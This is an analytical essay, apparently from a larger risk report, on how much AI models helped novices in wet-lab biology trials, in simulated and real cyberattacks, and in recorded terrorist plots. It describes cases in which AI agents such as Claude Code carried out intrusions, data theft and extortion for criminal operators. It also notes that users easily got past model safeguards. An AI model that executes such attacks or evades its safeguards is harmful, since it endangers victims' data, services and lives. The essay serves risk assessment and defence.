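In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial so far of what beginners can do in a wet lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), of which Righetti is a senior author, describes the trial. It assigned 77 volunteers to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. Most were undergraduates, about half of them from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main kinds of work involved. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

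The researchers set five tasks that used low-risk materials and resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave the volunteers goals but no instructions, and had them choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

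The primary endpoint was finishing all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
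| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the control group and four in the AI group finished the core tasks, so chance differences in one or two volunteers' results could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant effect, but this is weak evidence against a modest one.

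The trial is better evidence against a large gain from AI. A 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from those counts, runs from about ten percentage points in the control group's favour to about seven in the AI group's favour. Righetti's scenario requires a gain of ten points, which is outside that range. The comparison is loose because his scenario involves a more complex virus and people with more time, but mid-2025 models do not seem to have provided that gain.

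The secondary results tend to favour the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks, got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The 22 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. Among volunteers who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 per cent of the control group. That difference is statistically significant, but excluding volunteers who attended fewer sessions can undo the balance that random assignment created.

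### What a factor of 1.4 could mean

After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). They estimated a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helps at all.

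In the stage model, even a gain as small as a factor of 1.4 can compound. Suppose that a project consists of five such tasks in a row, that AI multiplies the chance of success at each by the same factor, and that each chance is measured among people who have already passed the earlier tasks. A factor of 1.4 then multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.4⁵, or about 5. On these assumptions, the trial's interval is compatible with AI multiplying the chance of finishing by anything from about 0.2 (0.74⁵), a reduction of about four fifths, to about 120 (2.62⁵).

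These assumptions make the upper end too high. Since 55 per cent of the control group succeeded at growing cells, help could at most multiply that rate by 1.8. For measuring liquids, the limit is below 1.3. These two limits alone reduce the upper estimate from 120 to about 42. The interval also allows for differences between tasks, so using its upper end for all five tasks assumes that AI is exceptionally helpful with every one.

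A further check comes from the pooled model's own estimate for the three core tasks together, which is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would have given 2.9. The gap arises largely because the volunteers differed in ability, which weakens compounding just as it did in the stage model. Multiplying the control group's three core rates, 55, 18 and 12 per cent, gives 1.2 per cent, yet 6.6 per cent of the group finished. (The volunteers also had to succeed with cells before they could attempt the virus, so the 12 per cent already includes the earlier task.)

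The factor of five is an illustration, and 1.32 is the better estimate for what the trial tested. Neither figure extends to a real attack, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials himself, carry out the tasks as one project, and then release the result.

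### Tests on a computer

AI has helped beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biological problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, switching between AI and the ordinary internet between tasks. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer coding task each, with or without AI.

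After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times the control group's rate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the two groups' odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a design problem on which the control group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53, after the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. Some of the model instances refused to help with that problem, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is not very reliable. It does fit the idea that much of AI's value to a beginner lies in finding the right source.

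The best-known of the eight sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by virologists for SecureBio. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies exactly which are true. Guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Novices with only the internet scored 5 per cent, not far from guesswork. Expert virologists with the internet but without AI scored 22 per cent, and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

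Outscoring virologists on this test does not make a beginner a virologist. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they were at a disadvantage if the novices took longer. The novices' score also comes from only ten people. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, acknowledges that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. That developer used only the questions without images, so its model's score cannot be compared with scores on the full test. Many other published scores should be interpreted with similar care.

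Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were sometimes overruling good advice or failing to ask for it. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for novices without AI. Misplaced certainty matters more in a laboratory than on a written test, because it can waste weeks of work.

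About 90 per cent of the AI users also gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, even though these were closed models in ordinary use. The questions were about biology that also has peaceful uses, so the models might not have helped as readily with an obvious plan for an attack.

### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

The models in the Active Site trial already did very well on written tests. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One explanation for the poor laboratory results is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery and writes that a student can need more than 50 attempts just to learn to move liquid properly with a pipette. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than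 any single AI model, which supports her view that demonstrations can teach things that text cannot.

The success rates for individual tasks are weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Without a teacher or AI, more than three quarters of the control group passed the liquid-handling task, and more than half kept human cells alive and growing. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell work to be hard because it relies on tacit skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a defence. The control group's results suggest that beginners can pick up some of those skills in weeks, but not that they can easily combine them, since 93 per cent of the group failed to finish the core tasks.

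Bad advice is another explanation. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the volunteers' conversations and notebooks to see how much this mattered. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task at which the AI group did worse.

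That task began on the computer, where volunteers had to work out which materials to use. The original analysis counted 56 AI users who requested the right ones, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29 and about twice the rate that the original count implied. A lack of hands-on skill therefore explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

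If all 60 AI users who requested materials had started with a workable plan and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the control group. The estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest. Still, it shows how better advice could have turned the AI group's slight disadvantage into a clear advantage without any improvement in manual skill.

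Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. This is the most specific evidence for the objection that the trial's models are out of date. But it comes from testing new models on old problems, and nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated such trials as future work.

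Recent tests of models alone have given mixed results. The virology scores have risen a great deal since o3. Yet Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI systems the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were drawn from what the laboratory had decided. The systems interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their answers after a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A system may disagree with one laboratory's decision without being wrong, and Reilly and colleagues work for the company that built the test. OpenAI introduces a further test of 100 routine tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, and notes that existing tests use images selected for scientific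 papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

Critics of the trial also object that the volunteers used AI badly. Two in five of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work, which is one of the main ways a model could spot a problem. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use the tools, and would be more motivated than a student paid by the hour. But the volunteers who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, which suggests that more practice would not be enough. The volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would lack, including a free laboratory and no need to hide.

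*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with wet-lab experience, tried a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. The volunteers also weren't working entirely alone, because experts helped anyone who got stuck.

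The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In early sessions they tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that confident errors like this can waste hours and lead beginners to improvise unsafely. A later text-based model did not make this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

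### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most overestimated how well the volunteers would do and how much AI would help them.

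| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn, but with only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could be noise. The errors matter because estimates of biological risk, including Righetti's, use expert opinion to fill many of their gaps. Here, the experts' errors made AI look more dangerous than the trial found it to be.

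The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Thirty of them did not change their estimate, and nine raised it. They evidently based their estimates only in small part on a single trial of beginners using last year's models.

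Parry and colleagues then considered a more worrying hypothetical result. In a repeat of the trial with newer models, 25 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of the control group. Given this fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7 per cent, roughly double the original 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.3 per cent for a scenario in which half the volunteers succeeded.

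The risk rises less than the uplift partly because the question covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts and states, as well as attacks by beginners. For example, the figures would fit if beginners accounted for a third of the original risk and only that part grew fivefold, since 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. This split is hypothetical, as the forecasters did not give one. Their answers also describe what they would believe after seeing such a result, rather than how much risk the uplift itself would cause. They would conclude from a fivefold gain that AI had become better at biology in general, and they might worry about uses that the trial did not test.

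The forecasters did not expect to see that gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models no longer made some of the old mistakes. Parry and colleagues also note that models' test scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected.

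### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trials have studied the wrong people. Someone with training knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so experts should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a trial finds that undergraduates can finish the core tasks, the same models may have been helping experienced biologists for years. The suspect in the anthrax letters was a specialist, and Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that the difference in expertise may explain why their results differ so much from reports of AI speeding up researchers' work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that experts in neighbouring subjects might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

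The reply is that there are far more beginners. The expected number of capable attempts can be calculated from Righetti's table by multiplying the number of people in each group by their yearly rate of attempts and by the share able to make the virus. Without AI, biologists with doctorates account for about half of these attempts, although they are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who could afford to try. If AI doubled the share of these biologists able to make the virus and did nothing for anyone else, the total would rise by about half. If it did nothing for the biologists but gave everyone else the gains in his scenario, including their greater willingness to try, the total would be more than ten times as high.

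On those figures, uplift to beginners and half-trained people would be the larger danger if it happened, but uplift to experts is more likely to have happened already. The calculation leaves out later obstacles and assumes that every success does equal harm, whereas a specialist might choose something deadlier. Dividing people into experts and beginners is also too crude, because in Righetti's AI scenario about 70 per cent of the capable attempts come from science graduates, who are neither specialists nor complete beginners. The Active Site volunteers, half of whom were studying biological subjects, were close to that group.

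Few trials have tested how much AI helps trained people in the wet lab. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls for pilots of expert trials to begin now, but expects such trials to be much harder to run than trials of novices. Experts are scarce, and their experience varies so much that two small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could account for these differences by comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI and on a matched task without it. Success is also harder to define for original research than for a known procedure.

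*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which discusses the Hong and Zhang trials together, describes a case that neither kind of trial covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less. But the novice would have to get the order past the people who run the laboratory, which brings back the risk of detection that working alone was meant to avoid.

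Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, concludes that an unskilled person without substantial resources would find the full chain of steps nearly impossible, even with AI help at some of them. She notes that fewer than 8 per cent of the volunteers finished a basic workflow, which used a virus simpler than influenza and had no delivery stage. The trial supports her conclusion for mid-2025 models and real beginners. It is less certain for people with some training, and for models that give better advice at the steps where the volunteers went wrong.

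### What the developers have concluded

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025, before the Active Site results came out. Hindustan Times reports that they did so because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create known biological threats. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far greater damage.

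This kind of rating is a precaution and does not measure an effect. When OpenAI first applied its High level, to a product called ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two companies with the same evidence could reach different ratings if one demanded more proof of safety. As models began to outscore experts, the older tests also stopped being reassuring, so a company may move to a higher level because it can no longer show that the lower one applies.

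Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also caution that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In the same period, Amodei estimated that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. The Active Site trial's interval for the core tasks includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic was not measuring the same thing.

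Better evidence will be slow to arrive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while the volunteers were at work. The post for METR proposes running such trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. It acknowledges that a dangerous model might then be in use for some months before a trial revealed the problem, and suggests this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. It adds that the proposal does not suit releases that a developer cannot reverse, which include publishing a model's weights.

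## Cyberattacks by one person

Most of what stopped the volunteers in the Active Site laboratory doesn't apply to computer attacks. The work consists of typing commands and reading the results, so a model connected to a computer can do it without relying on its user's hands. A failed attempt usually sets the attacker back minutes rather than weeks, and he can repeat it or try somewhere else. He also needs no materials that a supplier might ask about.

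One person can launch cyberattacks on many targets at once, whereas a lone attacker in biology might manage one serious attempt in his life. If an intrusion succeeds against only one organisation in 50, someone who tries 500 can still expect ten successes. AI could therefore help a lone hacker a great deal by letting him make more attempts, even if it did not improve his chance of success at each one.

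A would-be hacker without AI can already buy tools on a criminal market. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms had already made attacks much easier for less skilled people. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until someone pays.) A model therefore adds less than it would if beginners had no such tools. It may still matter to someone working alone, because buying a kit means dealing with other criminals, who may cheat him or lead the police to him.

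### Help and delegation

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands and react to the results. It can carry out an attack for someone, rather than only advising them as a chatbot would. Two RAND studies suggest how much this difference may matter.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which participants with different levels of skill tried three complete attacks on test systems. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed at the harder attacks with or without it.

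In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. The human participants had had eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

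The agents ran on newer models than the chatbots, so we can't determine from this comparison how much of the gain came from delegation. The researchers also ran the agents themselves instead of recruiting new beginners, and in one case a model saved time by building on progress that another had left behind. Even so, the result suggests that tests of beginners using chatbots can badly underestimate what beginners could do with agents. In the biology tests on a computer, models working alone often did better than novices using them, and someone who delegates the whole task has fewer chances to interfere with the model's work.

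A competition run by Hack The Box, a security-training company, provides contrary evidence. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But the result fits the idea that a beginner still has to notice when an agent is stuck or wrong.

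### Cases with one operator or a few

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for weak points, broke into networks and decided which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote the ransom notes. The operator supplied a file of preferred methods and a cover story, and directed the work towards making money. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, which would be a serious crime but far short of mass harm.

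*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report from Amazon's cloud business, gives a better idea of what AI can do for someone with little skill. It describes a Russian-speaking criminal, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in just over five weeks in early 2026. Some of the devices belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer victims than devices. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write most of the tools, then ran the tools.

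The intruder left their plans on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's investigators could read them. The notes recorded repeated failures against all but the easiest targets. When conditions differed from the AI's plan, the intruder couldn't adapt it and moved on to a weaker victim. Among these cases, those failures are the closest thing to a comparison without AI, and they show how little the intruder could do when the AI could no longer help. Amazon concludes that AI supplied scale and efficiency rather than deeper skill. The intruder also tried to reach backup servers, which criminals often do before locking a victim's files, but Amazon does not report that any ransomware followed.

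Reports disagree on how many people carried out an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes it to a single hacker, and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* to a small group. Both rely on Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that investigated the breach. SC Media reports that Claude Code ran about 75 per cent of the commands sent to government computers. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker gave Claude instructions in Spanish and that the stolen material included tax and voter information.

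Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the clearest case of a lone actor. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, news organisations, think-tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included party donor and member records, student applications and about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The activist chose the targets, Claude's agents explored them and checked one another's findings, and Claude helped write the attack software. The activist also used Claude to build a site where anyone could search by name for people associated with a political movement. The site held tens of millions of entries, many of them from older leaks.

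The activist could expose a very large number of people without physically harming them, although someone else might use the site to find and attack a person listed there. The activist also paid nothing for the AI. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and banning an account does little to stop someone who is using other people's.

Anthropic suspects that several other operators in the September report were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One affiliate's operation stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. It then stole login data covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These people may not count as lone actors, because they were part of a wider operation, but the cases show how much work a few people can now delegate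 to AI.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. It concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

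Yet the state-linked groups chose their targets differently and persisted longer. One operation that Anthropic links to Russian espionage pursued more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When it could not reach people directly, it compromised companies that ran hotel internet services. Its agents rebuilt its tools whenever security software detected them. The intruder Amazon described gave up on difficult victims because any victim would do. Someone trying to shut down a particular power grid would need to persist as the espionage operation did.

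Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic published the September report while planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic can examine the accounts directly, which outsiders can't, but it selected these cases because they were notable and new. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. None of these figures shows what the same people would have achieved without AI.

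Anthropic also says that people in the September cases still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Greater AI autonomy let attackers do more and work faster, but it did not determine how much damage each break-in caused.

### The 32-step simulated attack

Simulations can test what a model does without a skilled person guiding it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,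 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. The newer Mythos Preview's improvement on the earlier version's three successes is weak evidence of progress, because if both versions were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, provides stronger evidence. The earlier version could not complete it, and the newer one did so in three of ten attempts.

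Long attacks require high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need about a 96 per cent chance of success at each one to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98 per cent to finish six. So a small improvement at each step can double the rate of completed attacks, as in the stage model for biology.

Defenders can lower the chance of a successful attack by the same arithmetic. AISI started the model inside the network, with nobody trying to stop it and no penalty for setting off alarms. If each step gave a defender a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of noticing the attack and ending it, the chance of escaping notice for all 32 steps would be 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A model that finished 60 per cent of its attempts on the undefended network would then finish about 12 per cent. Real networks may be much harder or easier to attack than this example,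 and AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

A 12 per cent chance of success would still be enough for an attacker who did not care which victim he hit. If he tried 20 such networks, and the attempts were independent, he would have about a nine in ten chance of taking over at least one. He would also need access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on models of that class in the cases it investigated. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what lone attackers could do once similar models become widely available than of what they can do today.

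### From intrusion to loss of life

Most recorded damage from hacking is to money and data. The criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 case attacked healthcare providers, among others, but threatened to publish their data instead of locking their computers. That harms patients' privacy without necessarily interrupting their treatment.

One person could cause very costly damage long before language models. In 2000 Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, released a self-copying program called ILOVEYOU, which infected millions of computers and did an estimated billions of dollars of damage. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, another self-spreading program. The White House estimated its damage at more than $10 billion. Like a contagious virus, such a program keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker, so financial losses from cyberattacks may have a heavy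 tail too.

In 2023 Lloyd's of London estimated that a major attack on financial payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The attack is hypothetical, and the figure doesn't measure how likely it is. This potential cost helps explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's panel ranked cyberattacks first among likely causes of a major AI disaster. An attack could pass the panel's $100 billion threshold, about ten times the estimate for NotPetya, without killing anyone.

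The best evidence that cyberattacks cause deaths comes from hospitals. A 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed thousands of appointments and operations. King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota estimated that from 2016 to 2021, ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The estimate leaves out other patients, so the full toll was probably higher. But the deaths were spread over many attacks and six years, unlike those in Nice or Las Vegas.

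Killing people by attacking the power supply is harder. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Engineers restored the supply within hours by operating equipment manually. A longer winter blackout could kill people, but the attacker would have to keep the power off while engineers worked to restore it.

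The best-known attack on a water system by one person needed inside knowledge. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy, Australia, used those controls to release about 800,000 litres of sewage into parks and rivers. The sewage killed fish and plants, but no people. Like the Germanwings co-pilot and the suspect in the anthrax letters, Boden gained the means to attack through his work.

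AI might supply some of that inside knowledge. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial controls. The newer version succeeded, which is a warning, but the network was small and undefended. No simulation of this kind includes the engineers who can take over by hand or the safety equipment that may shut down a real plant.

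The recent case closest to physical harm involved an energy company. According to Anthropic's September report, hackers with suspected ties to ShinyHunters claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not report that they used this control to hurt anyone. The hackers wanted money, and deaths would have brought them far more police attention.

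A person who wanted to kill people could not rely so heavily on trying many targets. There are few power grids, and breaking into a hundred shops would not disable one. Hospitals are more exposed because there are thousands of them and many have weak defences. An attacker who used agents to disrupt a large number at once might cause dozens of deaths, even if each hospital lost only one patient. Estimating the deaths from such an attack requires evidence of how often agents succeed against defended hospitals and how quickly staff can restore care. AISI's undefended networks cannot provide this evidence, but AISI is building new ones with active defences.

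## What recorded plots and attacks show

Unlike the laboratory trials and AISI's simulated attacks, police and court files include people who wanted to kill. Since January 2025, several of these files have described attackers who consulted a chatbot beforehand. For each attack, we can ask what the attacker would have done with only a search engine.

### Five attacks

On 1 January 2025 a serving soldier in the American Special Forces blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police released questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. They called the attack the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense. OpenAI said the answers contained only information already public on the internet,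 along with warnings. There is little reason to doubt this, since the device was made largely from goods that anyone can buy. Without the chatbot, he would probably have spent longer searching and built much the same thing.

In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. A later federal complaint described records of him using an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions. It also accused a second man of sending him large quantities of an explosive ingredient and staying at his house for about two weeks, during which the two experimented in the garage. The second man died in custody before trial, so no court tested the account. If the account is accurate, the bomber had a supplier who shared his interest and months to practise. With that much help, he was barely a lone actor,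 and the chatbot probably did not give him anything he would otherwise have lacked.

The same month, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. According to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026), he gave no political motive in his manifesto and wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". GNET reports that he used generative AI to draft the manifesto and prepare for the attack. A model may have given him useful information, but many people have carried out similar stabbings without any advice.

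In February 2026 an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed eight people, most of them at a school. Breaking Defense says the attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over conversations about violence, and had decided not to tell the police. Sharing the company's records with the police might have done more to prevent the attack than the chatbot's answers did to help the attacker.

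The deadliest of the five was a car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes a report by the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism that links the plot to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell. The cell's "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build a device. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, quotes a passage from the Indian investigators' charge sheet about making a rocket, but the bomb that killed people was in a car. Some of the chemistry may apply to both, but the quotation does not show how much the engineer learned from ChatGPT and how much from YouTube.

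AI most plausibly made a difference in the Delhi attack, because a man with a technical problem asked a model about it. However, he belonged to a cell with several members. In the other four attacks, there is no public evidence that the attacker needed AI to complete any step.

### Counting cases

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks such incidents. By October 2026 it had listed more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. They involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

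The tracker's 70 deaths occurred in attacks where someone used AI, but some or all of them might have happened without it. Suppose that AI multiplied each attack's chance of success by a factor *r* and did not change how many people a successful attack killed. The share of deaths that would not have happened without AI is then 1 − 1/*r*. If *r* is 1, AI caused none of the 70 deaths. If it is 1.4, AI caused about 20, and if it is 2, about 35. The tracker would show 70 deaths in all three cases. Estimating *r* requires knowing how similar plotters fared without AI, and a list of plotters who used it doesn't include that information.

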